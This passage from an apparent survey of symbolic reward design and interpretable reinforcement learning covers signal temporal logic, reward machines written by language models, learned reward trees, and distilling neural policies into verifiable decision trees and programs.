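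Only the goal distance at step 3 affects this result. If the robot had been 3 m from the obstacle at step 1, or 0.2 m from the goal at step 2, the score would still be 0.05. As a reward at the end of an episode, the score therefore contains almost no information about which of the other actions were good. Methods that improve a path by following the score's gradient have a similar problem, because the gradient is zero for five of the six distances and jumps when a different step becomes decisive. *Robustness Measures and Monitors for Time Window Temporal Logic* (2023), which deals with a related logic, describes this kind of score as computationally challenging for gradient-based methods.

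One remedy is to smooth the minimum and maximum. *GradSTL* (2025) replaces the minimum of two scores a and b with

−k ln(e^(−a/k) + e^(−b/k))

where k sets the amount of smoothing. Applied to the final "and" in the example, with scores of 0.1 and 0.05, k = 0.01 gives 0.0499, almost the exact minimum. With k = 0.1, both parts matter. An extra centimetre in the obstacle part raises the result by about 0.4 cm, and an extra centimetre in the goal part raises it by about 0.6 cm. But the result itself falls to 0.003, and with k = 0.2 it is −0.065, a negative score for a run that satisfied the formula.

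*Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) avoids this fault by using arithmetic and geometric means, and guarantees that every satisfying run scores above zero. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) extends the idea to continuous time, so that the score reflects both how often and by how much a run meets a requirement. With averaging, however, a high score no longer guarantees a wide margin at the worst moment.

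Smoothing doesn't solve the memory problem. The robot can't tell from its position at step 3 whether it came too close to the obstacle earlier. For this formula, two extra inputs are enough: the lowest obstacle score and the highest goal score so far. A requirement such as "whenever the alarm sounds, reach the exit within 10 seconds" needs a timer for every alarm still pending. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, note that earlier methods either stored the recent history, which becomes intractable for long tasks, or handled only part of STL. They translate STL into a reward machine with clocks and give the agent the active machine states and clock readings as input. A policy that earns the maximum total reward of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. In their simulations, policies trained this way satisfied the formulas more often than policies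 trained with rewards based on robustness.

Bozkurt and colleagues also object to maximising average robustness, because a few excellent runs can outweigh many failures. Suppose one policy clears the 0.5 m limit by a metre in four runs out of ten and breaks it by 10 cm in the other six, for an average score of 0.34. A policy that clears the limit by 5 cm every time never fails, but its average is 0.05.

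Gómez Ruiz and colleagues combine the two forms. A reward machine tracks the stages of the task, and short STL formulas define the events that move it from one stage to the next. Events have to be judged before the episode ends, so they calculate the range in which a formula's final score must lie. After step 2 of the example, the final score could still be anywhere from −0.5, if the robot hits the obstacle, to 0.1, if it stops exactly at the goal. The range is more useful for formulas that cover only a few steps, so they recommend short formulas for events.

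### Reward code written by language models

A program is the most flexible way to write a reward, and language models can now write such programs from a description of the task. Much of this work starts from Eureka (2023), in which a language model writes a reward function in code, an agent trains with it, and the model revises the code based on the results. In *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces*, Memery and Subr (2026) consider the method effective but say its rewards lack interpretability and compositional structure.

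Even very short code can be hard to judge. The following made-up reward is for putting a cup on a shelf:

```
reward = -distance(gripper, cup)
if holding the cup:       reward += 1
if the cup is on a shelf: reward += 50, end the episode
```

If an episode lasts up to 200 steps, an agent that picks up the cup at step 20 and never lets go collects a reward of about 180, while an agent that puts the cup on the shelf at step 40 collects about 70. Each line of the reward looks sensible by itself, so the reader can see the fault only by adding up the rewards over a whole episode.

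Memery and Subr try to make reward programs easier to follow by expressing them in terms of patterns in a physics simulation, such as "ball rolls over obstacle". A language model evolves small programs that detect these patterns, with a penalty for length, and can then use the patterns to write a reward. The reward becomes easier to read, but a careful reader also has to check the detectors, and each pattern in the final library is a weighted combination of several detectors.

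Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, have a language model write reward machines instead. GPT-4o writes the machine, along with a Python function for each event and a sentence describing each state. A second model criticises the draft, and a person can intervene. The policy receives the sentence in numerical form, so experience with "pick up a blue key" can carry over to "pick up a red key". On three long MiniGrid tasks with keys, locked doors and obstacles, their agent achieved a nearly perfect reward, while none of the comparison agents made any progress. Their agent also learned to collect wood, stone, iron and finally a diamond in Craftium, a Minecraft-like 3D world.

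The machines they print are certainly short enough to read. They have four to six states and between four and nine non-zero rewards. For a task in which the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, the rewards are:

```
no key    -> has key:    0.2
has key   -> no key:    -0.2
has key   -> door open:  0.3
door open -> finished:   1.0
```

The four functions that detect the events take another 15 lines of Python. The penalty for losing the key cancels the reward for finding it, so the agent gains nothing by repeatedly picking it up and dropping it.

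In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) measured how often a language model writes a correct machine. They had the model generate ten machines for each of twelve tasks, such as "go to a red triangle, then a green triangle, then a blue triangle", and compared them with versions written by experts. Of the 120 machines, 114 behaved identically to the expert version for every sequence of events. The other six were malformed, which software can detect before training. When the researchers gave the model the list of events, all 120 were correct. The tasks are short and clearly worded, so vaguer instructions would probably lead to more errors.

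Recognising the events is the harder part. Parac and colleagues use a vision-language model to detect them in images, and a single false alarm can move the machine to the wrong stage. They therefore keep a probability for each machine state. Suppose the agent reaches coffee in 5 percent of steps, and a detector reports coffee in 90 percent of those steps and 10 percent of the others. One report then raises the probability of "has coffee" from 0 to only about 32 percent.

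When the researchers flipped 2 percent of the labels in a grid world, success on a task with ordering rules fell to 0.79 with these probabilities and to 0.55 without them. In a robot simulation with expert-written machines, the method put a cube into a drawer in 87 percent of episodes. The best comparison method, which had a vision-language model estimate progress on the whole task, succeeded in 6 percent. When the robot had to close and lock a drawer and a window, the method succeeded in 53 percent of episodes, compared with 97 percent with correct labels. The model was poor at recognising that the drawer and window were closed.

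### Choosing a form

| | Memory | Writing | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward machine | Explicit stages, but no unlimited counting | Easy for a few stages, long if subtasks can come in any order | Software can search the stages for loops and dead ends; event detectors need their own tests |
| LTL or STL formula | Implied by the operators; learning needs an automaton, clocks or a rewritten formula | Short, but requires knowledge of the notation | Software can test any recorded run against it |
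| Program | Whatever the programmer stores | Easiest for programmers and language models | Mostly by reading and running it |

A program that stores information has the same problem as a reward machine. If it records that the agent has the coffee, the agent needs that record as an input too. The survey by Yu and colleagues describes extensions that relax some of the limits of reward machines. Some handle numbers, and others allow for chance events, such as a coffee machine producing bad coffee 10 percent of the time. Researchers can also learn reward machines from experience, or use demonstrations to fill gaps in a reward program. People may not understand a formula even if it is short, and researchers have tested how well people read STL.

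### Typical faults

If a machine has a loop with a positive total reward, the agent can keep earning rewards without doing the task. Creus Castanyer and colleagues state that none of their machines has such a loop, but the one they print for robot manipulation does. The robot earns 0.2 for approaching an object and 0.4 for grasping it, and loses 0.4 for dropping it. Dropping the object also returns the machine to its start state while the gripper is still next to the object, so the robot immediately earns the 0.2 again. Ignoring discounting, fifteen rounds of this earn 3.0, while moving the object to its goal earns 2.9. Their agents still did well on most of these tasks despite the loop. Returning the machine to "near the object" after a drop would remove the gain from repeating it.

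An unreachable state or transition has the opposite effect, because the agent can never collect its reward. In the machine printed for Craftium, the rewards for stone, iron and diamond are attached to transitions from the start state, but the machine has no such transitions, so only wood earns a reward. The agent that Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained learned the whole sequence, so they probably used a corrected version.

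A wrongly scaled term makes one part of the task outweigh another. In the robot tasks, the first version of the machine led agents to grasp the object but not move it, until a person adjusted the rewards. Scaling also causes problems in STL. In the obstacle example, the goal part can never score more than 0.1, so any obstacle score above that has no effect on the total, and the robot has no reason to keep a wider distance. Mixing units makes this worse, because a minimum over metres and radians depends on the choice of units.

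Software can find profitable loops and unreachable states by searching the machine's transitions. Reading the machine without such a search is less reliable. *ARM-FM* instructed its critic model to look for unintended loops and unreachable states, and a person had adjusted the robot machine's rewards, yet the published versions still have the faults. Errors in the event detectors are harder to find because the machine contains only the detectors' names. In one MiniGrid task, the function "entered_goal_room" checks only whether the agent is in the five leftmost columns, which is correct only if the goal room is there.

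None of these checks can reveal a requirement that the designer forgot. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that reward machines do not solve this problem in general. The reward machine for the coffee task above has no event for spilling the coffee, so an agent that arrives at the office with an empty cup still receives a reward of 1.

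## Learning a symbolic reward from data

Writing a reward by hand means deciding what to reward and how much. Learning methods infer both from data. Some need only the total score of each episode, some need recordings of an expert, and some need people to say which of two episodes they prefer.

### Episode scores

If an environment gives only a total score at the end of an episode, an agent can't tell which of its actions helped. Learned Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards (LISR), the method that Sheikh and colleagues introduced in 2020, searches for a formula that gives a useful reward at every step. It maintains a population of 50 neural policies in two groups. The evolutionary learners change only by random mutation and by mixing the weights of two parents. Each symbolic learner has its own small expression tree, which turns the state and action into a reward, and trains its policy on that reward.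 One generation runs as follows:

1. Every evolutionary policy plays an episode. Its experience goes into a shared store, and its total score becomes its fitness.
2. The fittest evolutionary policies survive, and mixed or mutated copies replace the rest.
3. Each symbolic learner draws a batch of experience from the store, computes the rewards with its own tree and updates its policy network.
4. The symbolic learners play an episode each and receive a fitness in the same way.
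5. The trees of the best learners survive. New trees arise when two trees swap branches or a random branch replaces an old one.

The score therefore decides which trees survive, but the gradient updates use only the rewards from the trees.

Sheikh and colleagues tested LISR on four robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with five random seeds and 150 million frames for each. LISR clearly beat evolution alone on HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper, but was slightly slower on the simpler Swimmer. When they removed the evolutionary learners, so that every policy trained only on symbolic rewards, the policies did poorly on the robots but reached the maximum score in two small games, PixelCopter and Catcher. On the robots, the symbolic rewards were therefore useful only alongside evolution. Even that benefit may not come from their symbolic form, because LISR also adds gradient-based learning, and neural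 rewards in the same role might have helped as much. The only neural method in the comparison, which rewards the agent for surprising events, was a weak baseline. It learned nothing useful on the robots even though it also received their ordinary step-by-step rewards, from which standard algorithms usually learn these tasks.

Sheikh and colleagues print one reward that LISR found for PixelCopter, in which a helicopter has to avoid the floor, the ceiling and oncoming blocks. The table explains the reward line by line, using the operator definitions in their appendix. The letter a stands for the number that represents the agent's action.

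| Name | Calculation | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| p | the smaller of tan(cos(distance to block)) and cos(distance to ceiling) | positive or negative |
| x₁ | −abs(a − p) | never above 0 |
| q₁ | −abs(1 − distance to block) | never above 0 |
| q₂ | the largest of distance to floor, 1, a, q₁ and 0 | at least 1, so q₁ has no effect |
| q₃ | the largest of q₂, a, cos(0), position × block bottom, and block top × (block bottom − 1) | at least 1 |
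| y₁ | q₃ / 10 | at least 0.1 |
| y₂ | a² | never below 0 |
| y₃ | 1 / (position / 100), or 1 if the position is 0 | negative only if the position is |
| x₂ | y₁ if y₃ is 0 or less, otherwise y₂ | never below 0 |
| z | 1 if x₁ = x₂, otherwise 0 | 0 or 1 |
| reward | the smaller of a / 10 and z | see below |

Since x₁ is never above 0 and x₂ is never below it, they can be equal only if both are 0. That requires a = 0, and then the reward is 0 whatever z is. In all other cases z is 0. The whole program is therefore the same as

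reward = min(a / 10, 0)

The position, the floor, the ceiling and the blocks cancel out. If the game numbers its actions 0 and 1, the reward is 0 at every step. If one action is numbered negatively, the program penalises that action everywhere. Sheikh and colleagues don't give the numbering, but the agent would have no reason to avoid the blocks in either case. The printed program may therefore differ from the one that trained a successful agent.

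They count 22 operations in this reward, compared with 5,634 parameters in the neural method, and say it appears to rely on trigonometric functions of the positions. They claim only that it is easier to analyse, not that it is interpretable. The table supports this claim, because a person can check 22 operations by hand. However, checking them gives a very different result from what the program suggests at first sight.

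### Expert demonstrations

Recordings of an expert contain more information than a score, because they show how to succeed. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the expert's behaviour would be the best choice. Zhou and Li (2021), in *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*, made this search much smaller by having an engineer write the reward program and leave only the numbers blank. Their program for MiniGrid's key-and-door task works roughly like this:

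```
reach the goal:  ?1
unlock the door: ?2
close the door:  ?3, until the penalties would outweigh ?2
pick up the key: ?4 if the door is still locked, otherwise 0
drop the key:    ?5 if the door is still locked, otherwise 0
```

The engineer can also set constraints on the blanks. For example, ?1 must be the largest, and ?4 + ?5 must not be above 0, which rules out a profitable loop with the key. The method then fills in the numbers by repeating four steps:

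1. The agent plays several episodes and learns from the program, using the values that currently seem most likely.
2. A sampling network proposes other sets of values, and the program calculates the rewards that each set would have given in the same episodes.
3. A second network learns to tell the expert's episodes from the agent's. It outputs a number f for each step, and the estimated probability that the step came from the expert is e^f / (e^f + e^l), where l is the program's reward. If f and l are equal, the probability is one half.
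4. The sampling network shifts towards values that make these estimates wrong. It incurs a penalty if its most likely values break a constraint.

With ten demonstrations, the completed programs trained agents in fewer frames than the default reward, which comes only at the end of the task. With two methods that learn a neural reward from the same demonstrations, performance on the key-and-door task stayed close to zero. For the programs, a single demonstration was enough for this task and for KeyCorridor, where the key is in one of several rooms. In ObstructedMaze, where boxes hide the keys and balls block the doors, their performance dropped sharply with fewer than six demonstrations. A program that Zhou and Li completed in a two-room maze also sped up learning in a nine-room maze.

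The reward values clearly affect learning speed. In a larger KeyCorridor maze, the agent learned more slowly with random values that satisfied all the constraints than with the default reward. But the engineer still supplies most of the knowledge. When the agent unlocks a door, the ObstructedMaze program sets the rewards since the previous unlocking to zero, then rewards the earlier steps that helped, such as opening the box that held the key. The demonstrations only determine how large these rewards should be.

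Zhou and Li (2022), in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machine*, used the same idea for reward machines. A symbolic reward machine is a reward machine whose rewards can be left blank and whose transitions can depend on the whole episode so far, for instance on how many doors the agent opened before it found the key. In KeyCorridor, the agent learned nothing in five million steps with an ordinary machine and hand-picked rewards. Adding counters and conditions to the machine, with the same rewards, let the agent make progress. Changing two of the rewards by hand helped further, and reward values learned from demonstrations worked best.

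The inference is also simpler than in the 2021 method. A neural reward learns to separate the expert's episodes from the agent's, while the values in the machine's blanks are adjusted to minimise the squared difference from the neural reward. The neural reward is also penalised for differing too much from what the machine can express. This version needed only one demonstration, even in ObstructedMaze, but it failed there and in KeyCorridor when Zhou and Li removed the constraints. Constraints on the signs alone, such as "the reward for unlocking a door must not be negative", restored the performance. In KeyCorridor they worked slightly better than the full set, which had apparently excluded some good values.

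An engineer who uses either method has to write the structure first, whereas language models can now write whole reward machines without demonstrations.

### Human preferences

People can often recognise good behaviour without being able to demonstrate it or write it down. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, therefore asked people to compare pairs of episodes and rate how strongly they preferred one to the other. The result is a decision tree that has a reward, instead of an action, at each leaf. The method builds it in four stages:

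1. It estimates a score for every episode, so that the differences between scores match the ratings as closely as possible.
2. It divides each score equally among the steps of the episode.
3. It sets the reward of each leaf to the average share of all the steps that fall into it.
4. It splits leaves wherever this makes the shares within them more alike, then prunes the tree to balance accuracy against size.

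Suppose a good ten-step episode scores 5 and a bad one scores −5. Each step then gets a share of 0.5 or −0.5. If eight steps of the good episode and two of the bad one were near the goal, the leaf "near the goal" gets a reward of (8 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.3. The other leaf gets −0.3. The method cannot identify which steps made the episode good, so anything common in good episodes gets a reward.

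In four simple environments, Bewley and Lecue first used about 600 artificial comparisons, which they calculated from the true reward. Agents trained on the resulting trees did as well as agents with the true reward in two environments and slightly worse in the other two. With comparisons from 62 people, the method worked well for balancing a pendulum and landing a spacecraft, but failed in a maze and in RoboCar, where a car has to drive to a goal. The RoboCar tree explains why. In the version below, y is the car's vertical position, which starts at 0, and the bearing is the angle to the goal in radians, with 0 straight ahead:

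```
distance to goal < 1.16:      0.61
distance to goal < 5.84:      0.05
otherwise:
  y >= 1.68:                 -0.57
  y < -1.64:                 -0.46
  bearing >= 2.18:            0.25
  bearing < -2.15:            0.15
  bearing < -0.68:           -0.41
  any other bearing:         -0.05
```

The first two lines are sensible. The rest penalise the car for leaving a narrow corridor and reward it for facing away from the goal. In the recorded episodes, the car always started facing right, so it reached the goal most often when the goal was straight ahead. Staying in the corridor was therefore common in good episodes, and the method wrongly treated it as a cause of success.

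Collecting preferences while the agent learns can correct such mistakes if the collection continues long enough. In the landing task, one person's comparisons during the first 100 episodes produced a tree that rewarded being close to the ground at any speed, and the agent crashed. When Bewley and Lecue spread the same number of comparisons over more episodes, the new tree penalised fast descent, and the agent landed softly.

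In *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (2023), Bewley, Lawry and Richards applied reward trees to a simulated fast jet, with 30 possible inputs chosen in consultation with engineers. They replaced the rule for splitting leaves with one that picks the split that leaves the fewest wrongly predicted preferences. The learning loop starts with a single leaf worth 0 and updates the tree as the agent produces new flights; *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) gives pseudocode. The table shows how much performance the agents lost by training on a learned reward, where 0 means they did as well as with the true reward and 1 means they did no better than random actions.

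| Task | Neural reward | Tree, new rule | Tree, old rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow another jet's path | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase an erratic jet | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Approach a runway | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

These are medians of ten runs, each with 1,000 comparisons. The trees had about 20 leaves, so a readable reward reduced performance only slightly in these tests. In the chase, the agent with the best tree went below the safe altitude in only eight of 500 flights. Performance held up until about 20 percent of the comparisons were wrong. But formulas generated all the comparisons, and a real pilot's judgements may be harder to express in a tree than those formulas.

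Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, learned the reward as a soft decision tree, whose tests send each input left with some probability and right with the rest. The reward is the average over all leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching them. Training adjusts the tests and leaves so that the total rewards R(A) and R(B) of two episodes predict which one people prefer:

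probability of preferring B = e^R(B) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If the totals are 3 and 5, for example, B has an 88 percent chance of being preferred. After training, Kalra and Brown could keep the weighted average or use only the most probable leaf, which is easier to follow.

In cart-pole, they generated episodes with random actions and preferred those in which the pole stayed upright and the cart stayed on the track for longer. In such episodes, the pole nearly always falls long before the cart reaches the end of the track. The resulting tree has only three tests, depends almost entirely on the pole's angle, and contains no clear limit on the cart's position. Agents trained on it still scored a perfect 200 from the usual starting position. When the cart started at the edge of the track, they scored about 8, compared with 172 for agents trained on the true reward. Agents trained on a neural reward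 failed in the same way, but the fault became visible only after training and testing, while a reader could find it in the tree beforehand.

The tests can also take whole images as input, but this makes the tree harder to read. Kalra and Brown had to interpret each test by looking at the frames that it sent most strongly to the left or right. In the Atari game Beam Rider, they noticed that frames with a yellow flash had a reward of 0. The flash appears when the player destroys an enemy, but a similar one appears when the player loses a life. The agents trained on this reward moved to one side and never fired. On Atari, agents trained with the trees also scored lower than those trained with a neural reward, averaged over the middle half of the runs. In Beam Rider, these averages were 95 for the best tree and 255 for the neural reward.

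### Why the data fit many rewards

Many different rewards fit the same demonstrations or preferences, because these data show only which behaviour is better. For example, doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. If the data contain only demonstrations, a reward of 0 everywhere also fits, since it makes every behaviour equally good. Zhou and Li's constraints and Bewley and Lecue's small trees narrow the choice through assumptions rather than further evidence.

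Different reward functions can also give the same values on every recorded step but different values elsewhere. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a neural reward for a grid world in which the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal square. The training data gave the correct reward for each step, which is far more information than a preference provides. The network still learned a different rule, roughly "1 if no goal is visible, otherwise 0". This rule fits the training data because the agent covers the goal when it arrives. When Michaud and colleagues deleted the goal from the image, the network's output was close to 1 even though the agent had not reached a goal.

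Agents trained on this reward nevertheless performed almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, even in a new grid with two goals. A good return is therefore weak evidence that a learned reward is correct. Michaud and colleagues point out that this reward would fail badly if the grid contained an object that removed the goals, because the agent would head for that object.

### Simplifying a reward without changing its meaning

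Some of the ambiguity is harmless, and it can even help the reader. The potentials used with reward machines leave the best policies unchanged, so they can also turn a confusing reward into a simple one. Take a corridor with squares A, B and C and then the goal, a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 for entering the goal. If a designer chooses a potential equal to minus the distance to the goal and adds 0.9Φ(next) − Φ(current) to every reward, the result is:

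| Move | Original reward | Reward with potential |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 1.2 |
| B to C | 0 | 1.1 |
| C to goal | 1 | 2.0 |
| B back to A | 0 | −0.7 |
| Stay in A | 0 | 0.3 |

Walking straight to the goal is still better under the second reward, even though that reward seems to encourage standing still. Walking to the goal has a discounted return of 3.81, compared with 3 for staying in A forever. Under the original reward, these returns are 0.81 and 0. The potential adds exactly 3 to both, so their order doesn't change.

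Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, run this process in reverse. They take any reward, symbolic or neural, and search for the potential that makes it simplest. One measure of simplicity is the average size of the rewards, which favours rewards that are mostly zero. Another is the average change from one step to the next, which favours a smooth curve. In a grid world, they altered a simple reward with several potentials, including a random one, and their method recovered something close to the original each time.

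Rewards learned from data were harder to simplify. In the grid world, they remained noisy and difficult to understand. In mountain car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, they became clearly simpler but kept some noise. Jenner and Gleave conclude that the remaining noise is probably real error in the learned reward, which a faithful simplification should preserve. They also warn that a potential can make learning easier or harder. An agent trained on the original reward may therefore behave differently than a reader of the simplified reward would expect, even though both rewards have the same best policy.

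Algebraic simplification, as in the PixelCopter example, is stricter. The short formula gives the same reward as the long program at every step, so replacing the program with the formula can't affect training.

### What a readable reward explains

Reading a reward shows which behaviour earns the most, but training can settle on a different behaviour that earns nearly as much. This happened in one of the RoboCar runs. The tree gives by far its highest reward for being at the goal, so a reader would expect the agent to drive there.

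Two episodes from late in training were among the top tenth by total reward. In one, the car spent 104 of its 200 steps at the goal, earning about 63. In the other, it drove straight ahead for all 200 steps with the goal behind it, earning about 51. The tree's rewards partly explain this, since it gives 0.25 per step for facing away from the goal. But 83 steps at the goal earn as much as 200 steps of driving away from it, and the agent still never consistently prioritized the goal.

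Bewley and Lecue traced this to the start of training. Within 50 episodes, the agent had learned to avoid the penalties outside the corridor, so it explored less and mostly settled for the moderate rewards inside. They found this by counting how many steps the agent spent in each leaf of the tree over 1,000 episodes. The tree made the counts easy to interpret, but getting them required observing the agent as it drove.

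## Turning a trained network into a symbolic policy

Even when the reward is readable, a neural network still chooses the actions. Symbolic transformation produces a readable copy of that network. Copying the network is easier than learning a policy from scratch because the network provides an action to imitate for any state, rather than only the rewards available from the environment.

### Copying with repeated queries

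The full procedure has six steps:

1. Train a neural network until its return is high.
2. Run this teacher and record each state together with the action it chose.
3. Fit a symbolic policy that predicts the action from the state.
4. Run the symbolic policy in the environment and record the states it reaches.
5. Compute the action that the teacher would choose in each of those states, and add the new pairs to the data.
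6. Fit the symbolic policy again on all the data. Repeat steps 4 to 6 and keep the version with the highest return.

Steps 1 to 3 alone are called behaviour cloning, and the full loop is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). They used a human expert as the teacher in a racing game and a planning program as the teacher in Super Mario Bros.

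Behaviour cloning often fails because small errors take the copy to states the data don't cover. Suppose a copy of the cart-pole network picks the wrong push in 1 percent of the states the network visits. Its chance of getting through 500 steps without a mistake is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1 percent. One wrong push can tilt the pole further than the teacher ever did, which makes the next mistake more likely. A test on the teacher's own episodes would not reveal the problem, since the error rate there is still 1 percent. Step 5 adds the tilted states to the data, along with the pushes that correct them.

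*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) compares cloning with repeated queries to the teacher for lists of threshold rules. On Acrobot, a two-link arm that has to swing upwards, the two approaches did almost equally well because the task tolerates errors. On cart-pole, repeated queries clearly helped, and the rules recovered about 98 percent of the teacher's return. On LunarLander, where a spacecraft must land softly, the cloned rules failed however fine their thresholds were. With repeated queries, the return rose from −201 with coarse thresholds to 155 with fine ones, compared with 221 for the teacher. The paper attributes the remaining gap to the rules being too crude for the fine control that a soft landing needs.

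### The case against regression

Landajuela and colleagues, who search for formulas by their return, also tried fitting formulas to a trained network's actions. Their 2021 results look damning for the fitted formulas:

| Task | Formula fitted to the network | Formula searched for by return |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, with longer episodes | 211.82 | 1,000 |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 47.35 | 2,122.4 |
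| BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot | −110.77 | 311.78 |

They call the regression approach fundamentally flawed, but the fitted formulas had two separate disadvantages. The training data came only from the teacher's own episodes, and the fitting minimised average error instead of maximising return. Querying the teacher repeatedly removes the first disadvantage.

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of repeated queries. The researchers fitted roughly 40,000 small policies to trained networks, including linear formulas, decision trees and very small neural networks. DAgger did better than behaviour cloning on both classic control tasks and simulated robots. The copies almost always matched their teachers on classic control, but on average fell short on the robots and on Atari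 games. That average includes trees with four nodes and networks with two units per layer, so it is a poor measure of how well the best copy of each teacher did.

*Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) also combines repeated queries to the network with a search over programs. Its simple programs swung up a pendulum almost as well as the network they copied. Regression can therefore work well on easy tasks if the training data includes states that the copy itself visits. It is less clear whether regression can produce a short policy for a robot like Hopper.

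### VIPER and the cost of a mistake

DAgger treats all states alike, although a mistake may be harmless in one state and end the episode in another. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, use the teacher's action values to correct this. Their method, VIPER, gives each state the weight

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the value of the teacher's choice and the minimum is the value of the worst action. If the two actions in a state have values of 10 and 9.9, the weight is 0.1. If the values are 10 and 0, it is 10. VIPER then draws a new training set in which the second state is 100 times as likely to appear as the first. CART, a standard algorithm for growing decision trees, fits a tree to this set. A small tree can make only a few distinctions, and the weights direct them to the states where mistakes are expensive.

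When a teacher produces only action probabilities, VIPER uses the logarithm of each probability as the action's value. The gap between two actions' values is 0 if the teacher gives them 50 percent each, and about 4.6 if it gives them 99 and 1 percent. The weight therefore reflects how much more likely the network is to choose one action than the other, which may differ from how much the choice affects future reward.

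Bastani and colleagues also prove exactly how much return a copy loses. At each step of the copy's episodes, the loss is the value of the teacher's action minus the value of the copy's action. The sum of these losses over an episode, averaged over episodes, equals the gap between the two returns. Two mistakes per episode with losses of 0.1 and 10 therefore lower the return by 10.1, and disagreements between equally valued actions leave it unchanged. VIPER's weight is only an upper limit on the loss at a step, because it is calculated from the worst action instead of the one the tree chooses. If three actions are worth 10, 9.9 and 0, the weight is 10 even if the tree only ever confuses the first two.

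In Atari Pong, with the positions and movements of the ball and paddle as inputs, VIPER needed far smaller trees than DAgger:

| Return to reach (maximum 21) | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

VIPER needed a tree six times as large to gain the last point of return. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. Cart-pole was much easier. In a version where the cart also has to move right, a tree with a single test kept the pole up for all 200 steps.

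Bastani and colleagues also copied a controller for Half-Cheetah, the running robot from the reward-machine experiments. The tree had a return of 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network, which counts against the claim that regression is fundamentally flawed. But the tree needed 9,757 nodes, so the result doesn't support regression as a way to make a robot controller readable. MSVIPER, a later version, adapts the method to robot navigation.

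### Proving what a tree will do

Bastani and colleagues chose trees mainly because software can prove statements about them. Their clearest example is a toy version of Pong, in which a ball bounces off three walls and the agent moves a paddle along the bottom. VIPER produced a tree with 31 nodes that never missed the ball in 50 test games.

They then used Z3, a program that solves logical constraints, to search for any starting state from which the agent could lose. The ball starts in the upper half of the screen and has a minimum vertical speed, so 40 steps are enough for it to fall and come back up. Each leaf of the tree gives a fixed action, and the ball moves in straight lines, so the search can be written as a large set of linear inequalities. Z3 found a losing start near the edge of the screen, where the paddle oscillated and could miss the ball. The original network did not fail from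 this start, so copying the network into a tree had introduced the fault.

Bastani and colleagues repaired the tree by adding one test at the top, which selects a safer action in that region. Making the paddle one unit longer also worked. After either change, Z3 proved that the agent never loses, and each check took less than five seconds.

The other proofs cover less. For the cart-pole tree, Z3 proved that the pole stays up for ten steps under a linear approximation of the physics, although a full episode has 200. Bastani and colleagues also tried to prove stability, meaning that the cart and pole settle at their target. Neither the tree nor its neural teacher was stable, because the reward only required the pole not to fall. Using a teacher from control theory produced a stable tree with a linear formula in each leaf, but the proof covers only starting states within 0.03 of the target in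 every variable.

No model of the game was available for Atari Pong, so it was only possible to measure how far a state can change before the tree picks a different action. Measuring this took under three seconds per state. For a comparison network, the verification tool Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

Software can check decision trees that are too large for a person to read. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) fits a tree with about 1,800 to 4,200 internal nodes to each agent in a team. A proof about such a tree doesn't cover the original network, so it guarantees the agent's behavior only if the tree replaces the network.

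### Searching for a program that imitates a teacher

Fitting a program is harder than fitting a tree, because changing one line can alter everything the program does. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) uses a teacher to guide the search for a program. Its method, Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS), produced the racing programs described earlier. A designer first writes a sketch, a grammar that limits what a program may contain. The sketch for the racing programs limited them to switching PID controllers.

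The search starts with several programs that resemble the teacher, runs them all and keeps the one with the highest return. It then removes parts of this program, fills the gaps with other pieces that the sketch allows, and adjusts the numbers to bring the program's outputs as close as possible to the teacher's. It runs the closest candidate for a lap and adds the teacher's actions for the states visited to the data. The search ends when the return stops improving.

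Verma and colleagues removed one ingredient at a time and gave each version 12 hours. The table shows average lap times in minutes and seconds:

| Version | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural teacher | 0:54.3 | 1:49.7 |
| Full NDPS | 1:01.6 | 2:38.9 |
| Without "if" statements | 1:01.6 | 2:45.1 |
| Without a teacher | 2:07.1 | no lap |
| Without repeated queries | no lap | no lap |
| Without the sketch | no lap | no lap |

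On the easier track, searching without a teacher worked better than fitting programs only to the teacher's own laps, which is strong evidence for querying the teacher repeatedly. The "if" statements made almost no difference on that track, so a single PID controller for each action would have been easier to read and just as fast.

NDPS also found a very short cart-pole program:

```
if sum of recent cart positions > pole's angular speed:  push left
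else:                                                    push right
```

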